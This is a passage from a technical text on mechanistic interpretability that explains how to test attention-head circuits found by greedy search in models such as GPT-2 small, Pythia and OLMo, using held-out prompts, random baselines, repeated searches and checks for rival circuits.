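A circuit can also meet a threshold for accuracy but miss one for the logit difference. In GPT-2 small, a condensed circuit of 13 connections chose the right name 96 percent of the time but recovered only 58 percent of the logit difference. Across eight models on this task, the condensed circuits' accuracy ranged from 94.5 to 99.5 percent, and their recovery of the logit difference from 57 to 123 percent. Three of the eight would have failed an 80 percent threshold on the logit difference.

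Sager and colleagues' transformer shows a similar gap. A combination of sines and cosines fits the full network's logits almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. After pruning to 95 percent accuracy, the score was 0.44, so the small set's logits no longer follow the pattern that describes the full model.

"Ninety-five percent" in these studies therefore means something different from 95 percent recovery of the logit difference, so set sizes found under the two criteria are not comparable.

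### Scores that need no threshold

The *MIB* benchmark avoids the choice by scoring the whole curve. Let x be the share of the model's connections in the circuit and R(x) the recovery at that size. Nikankin and colleagues describe its two scores, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

CPR = ∫₀¹ R(x) dx

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − R(x)| dx.

CPR and CMD are the performance and mismatch scores from the comparison of greedy search with integer programming. CPR is the average recovery over all sizes and should be high, while CMD should be low. If recovery is 150 percent for half of the sizes and 50 percent for the other half, CPR is 1, as it would be for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5.

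The area under the curve combines results from thresholds at which different methods win. In the six-component example, the gain ranking has a CPR of 0.55 and the drop ranking has 0.48, calculated with components instead of connections and straight lines between the points. The best possible set at every size would give 0.68. The gain ranking scores higher because its small sets recover more, even though it needs all six components to reach an 80 percent threshold and the drop ranking needs only five.

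The benchmark computes its two scores on different circuits, because it ranks connections by their signed scores for CPR and by their absolute scores for CMD. On the "Mary" and "John" task in GPT-2 small, the greedy method had a CPR of 2.49, or 249 percent average recovery, and a CMD of 0.031. These can't come from the same curve, because a curve that stays within 0.031 of full recovery on average can't have an average recovery of more than about 103 percent.

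Improving one score can worsen the other. On the validation data, bootstrapping raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task but made CMD worse in four. For Qwen-2.5 on the names task, CPR improved from 2.26 to 2.62 while CMD worsened from 0.025 to 0.285.

Both areas also give most of their weight to large circuits, because nine tenths of the horizontal axis covers circuits with more than 10 percent of the connections. A curve that jumped from no recovery to full recovery at about 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,500 connections would have a CMD of 0.031. A method that was much better at finding circuits of 50 connections would barely change the CMD. Plotting size on a logarithmic axis would give small circuits more weight, but the result would depend on where the axis starts.

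An area is useful for comparing search methods on one model, but it doesn't identify a set, so anyone who wants to name the heads still has to choose a size.

### Comparing set sizes between models

The same threshold can require different numbers of heads in different models. Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 4 in each of two models. Ablating all the heads lowers the lead to a floor of 0 in the first model and 3 in the second, where the MLP blocks contribute more of the lead. If restoring each head adds 0.4 in both models, recovering 80 percent of the lost lead takes eight heads in the first and two in the second, because the floors differ.

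Draye and colleagues' comparison may have this problem. For each model, they tried replacing activations with zeros and with means, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. The ordinary and retrained models may therefore have had different ablations and floors. This difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of 61 heads against 9, but it could matter for a ratio of 1.4.

Differences in starting accuracy can reverse a comparison of circuit sizes. Sager and colleagues trained some perceptrons with 256 neurons per layer in the ordinary way and others with an equally strong learning signal for every neuron. At a threshold of 95 percent accuracy, the ordinary networks needed 77 neurons and the equalised ones 115. At a threshold two percentage points below each network's starting accuracy, the ordinary networks needed 95 and the equalised ones 88. The fixed threshold left the equalised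 networks much less room for pruning because they started at 96.7 percent accuracy on average, compared with 99.2 percent for the ordinary ones.

Circuits found by a search may also differ in how closely they match their models. Two of the models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied have 80,581 candidate connections each. The circuit used to choose the limit kept 4.3 percent of them in the model with 410 million parameters and 2.6 percent in the one with 1.4 billion. But the larger model's circuit matched less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.50 against 0.29 for the smaller model's. A stricter limit would have given a larger circuit, so these figures don't show which model needs fewer connections for an equally close match.

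A fairer comparison uses the same ablation and prompts for both models and plots their curves in the units of the measure, with the floor and the full value marked. For example, the number of heads needed to raise the lead from 1 to 3 then means the same thing in both models. If one model reaches every such level with fewer heads, the claim that it is more compact doesn't depend on a threshold.

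## Testing the set that comes out

A greedy search stops when its set reaches the threshold, so every set it returns has already passed one test on the prompts used to select it. The five checks below test the set further. Their order matters because a set that fails an early check often has to change before the later ones are worth running.

| Check | Procedure | What counts as failure | What failure means |
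|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New prompts | Measure recovery on prompts that played no part in the ranking or the search | Recovery clearly below the threshold | The search fitted accidents of its own prompts, or the set works only for their wording |
| 2. Each member | Ablate one member of the retained set at a time, keeping the others | Recovery stays at or above the threshold | The set contains an unnecessary component |
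| 3. The whole set | Ablate the set in the otherwise intact model | The output barely weakens, or it improves | Other components can do the same job, or the set works against the answer |
| 4. Random sets | Put random sets through checks 1 and 3, matching the number of components of each type in each layer | Many random sets do as well | The search found nothing special |
| 5. Repetition | Run the whole search again on resampled prompts and with new random seeds | The sets overlap little | The list of components depends on chance |

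All five assume that the code ablates the intended components. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an error that is easy to make in GPT-2. A matrix at the end of each attention layer mixes the heads' outputs, so code that zeroes "one head's slice" after that matrix removes part of every head's output. On a copying task, none of the five heads ranked highest with the faulty code were in the top five with the corrected code.

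### Selecting and testing on the same prompts

Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matters for a task, and each measured drop is noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the five heads with the largest drops will still average about 0.11. On new prompts, the same five heads would average about 0.

Double dipping is statisticians' term for using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about it to the 1940s and reports that it remains common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology.

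Greedy extraction adds a second bias through its stopping rule. Suppose seven heads truly recover 78 percent, which is below the stopping threshold, but happen to score 81 percent on the search prompts, which is above it. The search then stops at seven. An error in the other direction only makes the search continue, so the measured recovery at the stopping point tends to be too high.

Both biases shrink as the number of prompts grows. Huang ranked GPT-2 small's heads on 100 prompts and again on 100 others, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.974, so double dipping would have done little harm there. The risk is greater with 20 prompts, or with tens of thousands of connections to choose from. Geng and colleagues avoided double dipping by running each search on 100 prompts and testing the resulting circuits on others.

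If a set fails on new prompts and a researcher adds heads until it passes, those prompts have become part of the search. The enlarged set then needs to be tested on a third batch of prompts.

Testing the set on prompts with a new sentence template is a harder test than changing only the names. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so a set that works with new names but fails on new templates may still be right for the original template.

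### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for their circuit of 26 heads. With m(S) again standing for the average logit difference when only S is retained, and C for the circuit, they are:

- **Faithfulness:** |m(all) − m(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |m(C without K) − m(all without K)| is small for every group K of circuit members.
- **Minimality:** for every member v there is some group K of other members for which |m(C without K) − m(C without K and v)| is large.

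The faithfulness gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, which gives the figure of 87 percent. A simpler circuit, without the backups and the two heads that oppose the answer, had a gap of only 0.1, so it would look better on faithfulness alone.

The completeness test partly distinguished the two circuits. When K was a random group or a whole class of heads, the full circuit stayed close to the model and the simpler one did not. But Wang and colleagues also searched greedily for the worst K and found gaps of up to 3.09 in the full circuit and similarly large gaps in the simpler one, so neither is complete by this standard. Check 3 is the special case in which K is the whole circuit. Removing every member of the circuit leaves only the floor, so removing a complete circuit from the model should also bring the model down to the floor.

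In the minimality test, every head scored at least 1 percent of the original logit difference. This is a weak result, because Wang and colleagues chose a suitable K, the set of heads to remove first, for each head they tested. For heads 9.0 and 11.9, they first removed the name movers and the opposing heads, which lowered the logit difference to 0.45. Removing the head under test then lowered it to 0.41, a change of just over 1 percent of the original 3.56. Head 9.6 passed even though removing it raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, because the score is the absolute value of the change.

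With 25 other members, each head has about 34 million possible groups K, and it has to matter for only one of them. In the six-component example, all six components pass, even though four are enough for 80 percent recovery. A matters once B is removed, B matters once A is removed, and the other four matter anyway.

Wang and colleagues chose this design because they wanted an account that includes redundant parts. It is a fair test of whether a head has any role in the task. For a small sufficient set, check 2, in which K is empty, is the better test. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C4* requires running this check on every member and repeating it after each removal.

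### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

A change of 1 percent is also hard to judge without knowing what an irrelevant component would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supplied comparisons of this kind. A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it if the data would be very unlikely under it. In their three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal:

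- **Equivalence:** the circuit outscores the full model on about half of the prompts (within 10 percentage points).
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt is statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit changes the score more than removing a useless one would, in at least 90 percent of comparisons. To get useless connections, they added random paths to the circuit and removed a connection from those.

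A circuit passes if the test does not reject the null hypothesis. Two of the six circuits were hard-coded in transformers compiled from known programs, and researchers had found the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Origin | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x's in a sequence | Hard-coded | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence | Hard-coded | Pass | Pass | Pass |
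| Continuing a repeated sequence | Small trained model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in code documentation | Small trained model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "Mary" and "John" | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The hard-coded circuits show that a correct circuit can pass the tests, but not that a wrong one would fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a flaw. Almost any circuit would pass these two tests if too few prompts were used. The failures are more informative, and some were large. About half of the connections in the circuit for comparing years, and a fifth of those in the "Mary" and "John" circuit, could be removed without loss of faithfulness.

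In two more lenient tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit lacks the property being tested. For sufficiency, this means that the circuit beats fewer than 90 percent of random circuits on faithfulness. To reject that hypothesis at the 5 percent significance level with 100 random circuits, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of them. The two GPT-2 circuits did so even when the random circuits had 90 percent of the model's connections. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size will usually lack some of the many connections these circuits contain.

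The other lenient test, partial necessity, is a version of checks 3 and 4. Its null hypothesis is that removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit in at most 90 percent of comparisons. All four discovered circuits passed when the random connections came from the rest of the model, but the code-documentation circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model.

Oddly, ablating all of GPT-2 did less damage than ablating just the circuit when the replacements were activations from matched prompts. This effect disappeared with zero ablation, so check 3 is worth running with two kinds of ablation.

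### How to draw the random sets

Each random set should have the same number of heads in each layer as the extracted set, for example three in layer 0 and two in layer 9. Otherwise the comparison may only show that some layers matter more than others. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) gives an example from OLMo 1B, a language model with a billion parameters. On a task of continuing sequences such as days and months, ablating five selected heads lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points. Ablating random heads from the same layer, layer 0, lowered it by 57.5 points on average, so most of the drop came from the layer rather than the choice of heads.

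The random sets should also exclude the components being tested. This can be impossible when those components make up most of a layer. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which ablated up to 512 heads at a time, filled such layers with the lowest-scoring heads and accepted some overlap.

If k of B random sets do at least as well as the chosen set, the p-value (the probability of doing this well by luck) is

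p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

With five random sets, p can't be lower than 1/6, so even a perfect result can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, which requires at least 19 random sets. A single random set can be badly misleading. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating one random set in Pythia 1B raised the score from 4 to 36 percent, while eight further sets gave an average of 8 percent and a maximum of 28 percent.

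Huang compared the selected heads with 1,000 random sets and 1,000 layer-matched random sets. On held-out prompts, ablating a selected head lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The averages for the two kinds of random set were 0.029 and 0.051, and none of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412, so p was 0.001 in both comparisons. Huang averaged the drops from ablating heads one at a time and did not ablate the five heads together, so the result is evidence about the heads individually but little evidence about them as a set.

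Huang also tested whether the heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic. Removing them hurt copying more, by 0.139, but random sets matched that difference often enough to give a p-value of 0.078, which rose to 0.274 with 500 prompts. Removing heads that the model needs for everything will damage any task, so check 3 is more convincing if it includes an unrelated task for comparison.

### Six heads out of sixteen

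In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (May 2026), Rai and Ganguly trained their particle-collision classifier five times from different random seeds. They zeroed each of its 16 heads in every copy, ranked the heads by the average fall in the logit difference, and selected the top six. In one of the copies, those six heads alone scored 0.953, against 0.979 for the full model, which is 94 percent recovery with 0.5 as the floor.

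Rai and Ganguly ranked the heads and tested the set on jets from the same collection. With only 16 candidate heads and thousands of jets, the bias from this reuse is probably small. Average recovery does not show the variation between jets, which ranges from 99 percent recovery for those with few particles to 80 percent for the lightest third.

The set does worse on check 2. Without the last head added, the other five score 0.947, or 93 percent recovery, so that head is unnecessary at a 90 percent threshold. The first two heads added recover 82 percent, so a search with an 80 percent threshold could have stopped there.

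The baseline was 200 random sets of six heads. These averaged 0.869, about the same as the strongest head alone, and eight matched or beat the chosen set. That gives p = 9/201, or 0.045, which is only just significant. The random sets were not matched by layer, although the chosen set has three of the four heads in the second layer and none in the third. Only 96 sets have the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set, so it would be easy to test them all.

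The five copies agreed on the same six heads, differing only in their order. Rai and Ganguly take this as evidence that the circuit reflects the task rather than one random starting point. But this much agreement is surprising. The four heads of a layer are interchangeable before training, so separately trained models should put the same function in differently numbered heads. By chance, the strongest head in the first layer would have the same number in all five copies only 1 time in 256. Perhaps the copies shared some of their starting weights, in which case they are weaker evidence than five independent models.

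### Heads that focus together

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) applied checks 3 and 4 to sets chosen without measuring any effect on the output. Xu recorded how sharply each head focused on a single token in 2,000 prompts, and grouped heads that tended to focus on the same prompts. The "closure test" then zeroed a whole group and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size. Removing a useful group should raise the loss, which is the prediction error. The last column gives the group's result minus the random average, divided by the standard deviation of the random sets.

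| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Change for random sets | Standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, repeated sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.83 |
| Pythia 1B, repeated sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.05 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 1.95 |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.64 |

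The 36.4 is high because the five random sets happened to give nearly identical results, which makes the standard deviation in the divisor tiny. The damage itself is smaller than in the first row. A standard deviation estimated from only five values is unreliable anyway.

The last row is the most useful. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. A grouping of heads appeared only after Xu sorted the prompts by the sub-networks they used. The grouping was statistically solid, but removing the group improved the predictions. The group would have passed a test that measured only the size of the effect and not its direction.

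For Pythia on natural text, the loss hardly changed, but the target logit fell by 3.00, which was 52.5 standard deviations from the random sets. Xu concludes that later layers repaired most of the damage, and recommends the target logit as the main indicator. That choice is doubtful, because a fall shared by all the logits changes no prediction. Accuracy also fell, from 28 to 21 percent, which is better evidence that the group matters.

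Xu found and tested the groups on the same prompts. This biases the test less than it would in greedy extraction, because Xu did not choose the groups by how much damage ablating them caused. Layer matching is a bigger concern, because Xu describes it for the repeated sequences but not for the natural text, where OLMo's ten heads all come from the first two layers.

### Running the search again

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, and notes that researchers seldom report the estimate's uncertainty. *Demystifying Variance* shows a simple way to report it. For each task, the researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, searched for a circuit on each sample, and computed the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits.

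Changing the random seed can mean retraining the model, as in the jet study, or changing only the random choices within the search. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeated its search 40 times on each of 100 image classes and found an average overlap of 0.973, but those seeds changed only the method's random deletions. A ranking by exact drops has no such randomness, so it returns the same set every time unless the prompts change.

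A search can make the same mistake on every sample, so high overlap between the sets it finds doesn't show that they are good. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work that found measuring overlap can't replace measuring faithfulness, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports the two separately for the same reason. A paper that repeats the search should therefore report each set's recovery on held-out prompts.

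Repeating the search 20 times is practical for the heads of a small model. One search for a 20-head set takes 166 runs per prompt, so 20 searches take about 3,300. The researcher can then report how often each head appeared. A head that appears in 19 of the 20 searches is a stable finding under that procedure, while one that appears in 8 may have been selected because of the choice of prompts.

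## Whether other sets would have passed as well

Repeating a search on new prompts shows how stable its result is. It can't show that the result is the only one, because the search may pick the same set every time and never test another that would have done as well. In the six-component example, four different sets of four components reach the 80 percent threshold:

- A, C, D and E
- B, C, D and E
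- A, C, D and F
- B, C, D and F

All four sets contain C and D, but that pair alone recovers only 30 percent. A researcher who searches once will publish one of the four sets, with no reason to suspect that the others exist.

### Two copies of the input

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, works through the smallest case of this kind. A network receives one bit, X. Components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the full network outputs X. An ablated component outputs 0.

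1. Check which retained sets reproduce the output. With only A retained, the output equals A, which equals X. The same holds for B alone and for both together. The empty set always gives 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1.
2. Prefer the smallest set that passes. This rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied.
3. Look for another preference to break the tie. Swapping A and B leaves the network exactly as it was, so any rule that treats the two alike gives them the same score.
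4. Set one component to a chosen value and compare the full network's output with that of each set.

| Intervention | Full network | Only A retained | Only B retained | Both retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Intervening on A doesn't change the output of the set that contains only B, because A is already ablated there. Only the set with both components matches the network in every row, so the preference for small sets excluded the right answer in step 2.

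Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when the available evidence fits several answers equally well. Here that happens because the output is overdetermined, meaning that either copy of the input is enough to produce it. Running the first test on more prompts would not distinguish between the tied sets. Adding new kinds of intervention can, and it can never add to the sets that match the network exactly.

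The second row of the table is an ordinary ablation, and it already rules out the set with only A. It is an example of Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. For single components, greedy extraction already measures both the drop when a component is removed from the intact model and the drop when it is removed from the retained set. If the second drop is much larger, something outside the set can probably substitute for that component.

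In a large network, pathways may be interchangeable on some prompts but not on others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

Even very small trained networks can contain several circuits that pass equally well. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions and exhaustively enumerated the possible explanations. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary, the same network had several circuits with zero error, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched it under intervention. The number of explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. Many incompatible circuits remained even after selection for both faithfulness and small size.

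### Searching for a rival on purpose

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, but a researcher can search for a second one that avoids the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this with a learned mask over the connections of GPT-2 small. Each connection e has an adjustable number l(e), which a function σ converts into a value between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the search favours keeping the connection. The search minimises

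task error + size penalty + completeness penalty + λ × (1/n) Σ σ(l(e)),

where n is the number of connections in the model and the sum runs over the connections in the first circuit. The last term is the overlap penalty, and λ sets its weight. The completeness penalty favours circuits without which the rest of the model fails.

For the "Mary" and "John" task, they set every connection outside the circuit to zero and counted an answer as correct if the right name was more probable than the wrong one.

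| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits shared 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 4.1 percent. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, an index of 1.9 percent. On eight other tasks, the two circuits for each task had accuracies between 91 and 100 percent and overlaps between 5 and 11 percent.

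Chen and colleagues argue that these alternative circuits are not backups, because all of them are active when the model runs normally. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it tested each circuit with the rest of the model silenced. In the last row of the table, removing the first circuit leaves 93 percent of the second circuit's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to about the level of guessing. This is also evidence against two independent routes. Either both circuits depend on some of the 96 connections they share, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is silenced.

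Chen and colleagues ran twenty searches with the overlap penalty, which gave circuits averaging 929 connections and 99.6 percent accuracy. Only 11 connections appeared in all twenty circuits, but those 11 alone still gave more than 90 percent accuracy. Random sets of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all twenty. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core, but the low overlap seems to come mostly from the other 900 or so connections in each circuit, which are hardly needed for accuracy.

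Three of those 11 connections reach 86.7 percent accuracy by themselves. They form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and the value input of head 10.7 to the output. This is surprising because head 10.7 normally suppresses the correct name. Without its query and key inputs, the head probably can't single out a name and attends equally to every position. It would then suppress every name it reads, but "John" more than "Mary", because "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once. If so, the chain gets the right answer by a kind of counting that the intact model doesn't rely on.

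Removing all three connections from the circuits the searches had found cut average accuracy to 52.3 percent. When Chen and colleagues excluded the three connections during the search, the search found no circuit with more than 80 percent accuracy on the whole task. They found good circuits only after separating the prompts by the order of the names, and they take this as evidence that no component is indispensable. But the answer is always the first name in one group and always the second in the other, so a circuit could pass by using position alone, without detecting which name is repeated.

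The number of other sets that pass also depends on how recovery is measured. With Edge Pruning, the Jaccard index between circuits trained only to choose the right name was as low as 0.064. When circuits were trained to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest index was 0.34. This fits the two-copy example, where fewer sets passed when the test was harder.

Chen and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that circuits with little overlap can preserve the same answers. If the contributions of connections roughly add up, there are so many possible subsets that some very different ones must have nearly the same sum. The answer stays the same if every logit changes by less than half the right token's lead. The proof explains why sufficient subsets are plentiful, but it doesn't identify which of them the model uses.

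### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also do different things. Each of their copying prompts contains five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word appears in the training data of Pythia, a family of open language models. Each band was one condition, and a fifth condition mixed the bands at natural frequencies. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts per condition for each of five models, which made 75 runs.

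The circuits appeared to specialise only slightly by word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than two from different bands, but the Jaccard index differed by just 0.013 to 0.032. In the largest model, the index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so most of the variation between circuits was present even within a band. Rare words also produced larger circuits in the four larger models.

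They then ran each circuit on words from the other bands. The last column of the table shows how much of a circuit's accuracy remained with only the connections found in all five conditions.

| Model parameters | Accuracy on the circuit's own band | Accuracy on other bands | Share kept by the strict core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| 160 million | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| 410 million | 96% | 95% | 53% |
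| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| 1.4 billion | 88% | 86% | 14% |

The strict core performs poorly as a circuit in the larger models. Adding the connections found in three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. The strict core contains most of the heads in the textbook copying mechanism. In this mechanism, some heads record which token came before each position, and later heads use this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

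In the largest model, transfer between bands was weaker in one direction, which the averages don't show. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 percent on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7 percent on the rarer ones. The rare-word circuits are larger, which may explain the difference.

Bayat Makou and colleagues put more weight on their finding that band-specific connections helped other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as their own. In all five models, however, the reported gain on a circuit's own band equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so the test seems to have added every connection outside the core, including many that the circuits for other bands also contain. This makes the finding less informative than it sounds. The accuracy of whole circuits on other bands is simpler and safer evidence.

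A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave a similar result. Connections found in at least three of five conditions recovered 99.6 to 103.8 percent of the circuits' accuracy on average, while the strict core again did much worse.

The interchange test used the model's internal state rather than the circuits. The researchers took the state at the last position of one prompt, inserted it into a run on another prompt, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94 percent of the time, and swapping between frequency bands changed the rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer, so two different mechanisms could pass this test if they wrote their answers in the same format. The answers also emerged later for rare words, so word frequency does affect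 some of the processing.

### A case with two real mechanisms

A method that never finds a difference would also make all circuits look equivalent, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task that requires two mechanisms. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, a small transformer must either copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

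Seven of the ten four-layer models learned both rules in training. In six of those seven, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged only copying, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers damaged only the memorised rule. This confirmed, before any circuit search began, that the six models used different components for the two rules.

The same search and transfer tests then distinguished the two rules in all six models. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on one another's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes. Their accuracy on the other rule's prompts was 57.7 percent, close to the accuracy of guessing between the two rules' answers.

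This is good evidence that the tests can detect a mechanism that changes with the prompt, but it doesn't show that they can distinguish two mechanisms that both work on the same prompts. In the two-copy network, a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B would transfer perfectly to each other's prompts, although they contain separate pathways.

### When a tie decides the overlap

Comparisons between circuits also depend on how the code handles equal scores. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with 1,024 attention heads to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75 percent of the weights were zero.

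Each model's top-ten list contained the heads with the most circuit connections passing through them. On prompts that both models solved, the two lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.666, equivalent to eight heads in common. But many heads tied, and the code broke ties by head number. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, leaving the circuits and connection counts unchanged, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a head in common. On prompts where the models narrowly failed, it fell from 0.554 to 0.027.

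Suppose 50 heads tie for first place in both models and the code takes the ten with the lowest numbers. The two lists are then identical, and the index is 1 only because the code chose heads by number. If it instead drew ten of the 50 at random for each model, the lists would share two heads on average, for an index of about 0.11.

Sheng and Fu compared two separately trained models, so the low overlap they found isn't evidence of rival circuits within one model. Their warning still applies to greedy extraction. Ranking GPT-2 small's 144 heads by the fall in accuracy over 100 prompts gives scores in whole percentage points, so many heads will tie, and the two heads in a perfect OR pair will tie on any measure.

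High overlap can also mean little when there are few candidates. In the sparse model, repeated searches gave an overlap index of 0.78 to 0.80 for groups of connections, but random choices from the same candidates gave 0.75 to 0.77.

### Many mechanisms, or many views of one

Two groups have found circuits that differ in structure but perform equally well, and they interpret them differently. Chen and colleagues interpret them as many competing mechanisms, each able to do the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret them as many samples of one computation, which differ because the search keeps different replaceable connections each time. Finding more such circuits won't settle the disagreement, since both groups already accept that they exist.

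Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results whether the model contains several independent pathways, and say that ablating several circuits together would provide the missing evidence. With two rival sets, the most useful version of this test is to remove two groups of components from the intact model, one group at a time.

| Removed from the intact model | Two independent routes | Two partial views of one mechanism |
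|---|---|---|
| Components that belong to both sets | Output survives | Output fails |
| Components that belong to only one set, taken from both sets together | Output fails | Output survives |

If the output fails in both rows, the sets probably share some necessary steps and contain alternatives for others. Each removal needs a comparison with removing layer-matched random sets.

Neither study reports this full test, but both removed whole circuits. In the Pythia models, removing any one of the 75 circuits left accuracy at 0.44 percent or less. Two circuits from the same band in the largest model typically share only a little over half of their connections, so removing one left a large part of the other, which could not do the task. GPT-2 small also failed with most of the rival circuit still present. In the two-copy network, by contrast, removing either copy changes nothing.

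These results suggest that the different sets are partial views of one mechanism with some replaceable parts, rather than fully independent routes. The evidence is stronger for the copying task than for GPT-2, because the completeness penalty in the GPT-2 search discouraged circuits whose removal left the task intact. That search would therefore tend to avoid returning one of two independent routes. The name movers and their backups show that some redundancy does exist.

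### Looking for other sets in practice

To find other sets that would have passed, a researcher should resample the prompts, break ties at random and, for a search that tests each component once, vary the order of testing. Resampling alone is not enough, because the search may settle each near-tie the same way every time. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer, its circuits averaged 353 connections, and 174 connections appeared in every run.

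A more direct method is to ban the members of the retained set one at a time. The researcher keeps the banned component ablated, builds a new set from the rest, and checks whether it reaches the threshold. In the six-component example, the retained set is A, C, D and E. B replaces A when A is banned, and F replaces E when E is banned, but no set passes if either C or D is banned. The researcher can reuse the original ranking, so each repeat requires only the adding and pruning stages.

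Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. The resulting core needs its own recovery test, because a component can be useful in every run and still be missing from most of the extracted sets. If component A appears in 11 of 20 sets and component B in the other nine, a majority vote keeps A and discards B, while a strict intersection discards both. Two components are probably substitutes if nearly every set contains one of them but almost none contains both.

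The overlap between runs belongs in the paper too, next to the overlap expected by chance. Sheng and Fu give a list of what else to report:

- which kind of circuit the study extracted, such as a compact set or a wider graph that includes supporting components
- the extraction rule and the threshold
- how the search scored components and broke ties
- the random baseline
- whether a head's query and key inputs count as one unit or two
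- the level of the comparison, such as heads, connections or groups of connections
- any control experiments that limit the claim

For the six-component example at 80 percent, the result to publish is C and D, plus one of A or B and one of E or F.

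## Whether the set is the mechanism or only a sufficient subset

Suppose a search over GPT-2 small returns eight heads that recover 90 percent of the lead of "Mary" and do equally well on new prompts. A researcher could present this result as any of four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | What greedy extraction supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: the heads are enough under this ablation | Recovery on new prompts with all other candidates ablated | Recovery on the search prompts |
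| Necessity: each head is needed | A loss when each head is ablated, both in the retained set and in the intact model | The drop in the intact model; the loss within the set only if the search includes pruning |
| Specificity: the heads serve this task more than others | Less damage to other tasks when these heads are ablated, and less damage to this task when other tasks' circuits are ablated | Nothing |
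| Algorithm: the heads carry out stated steps | Correct predictions of the output when the researcher changes the information the heads carry | Nothing |

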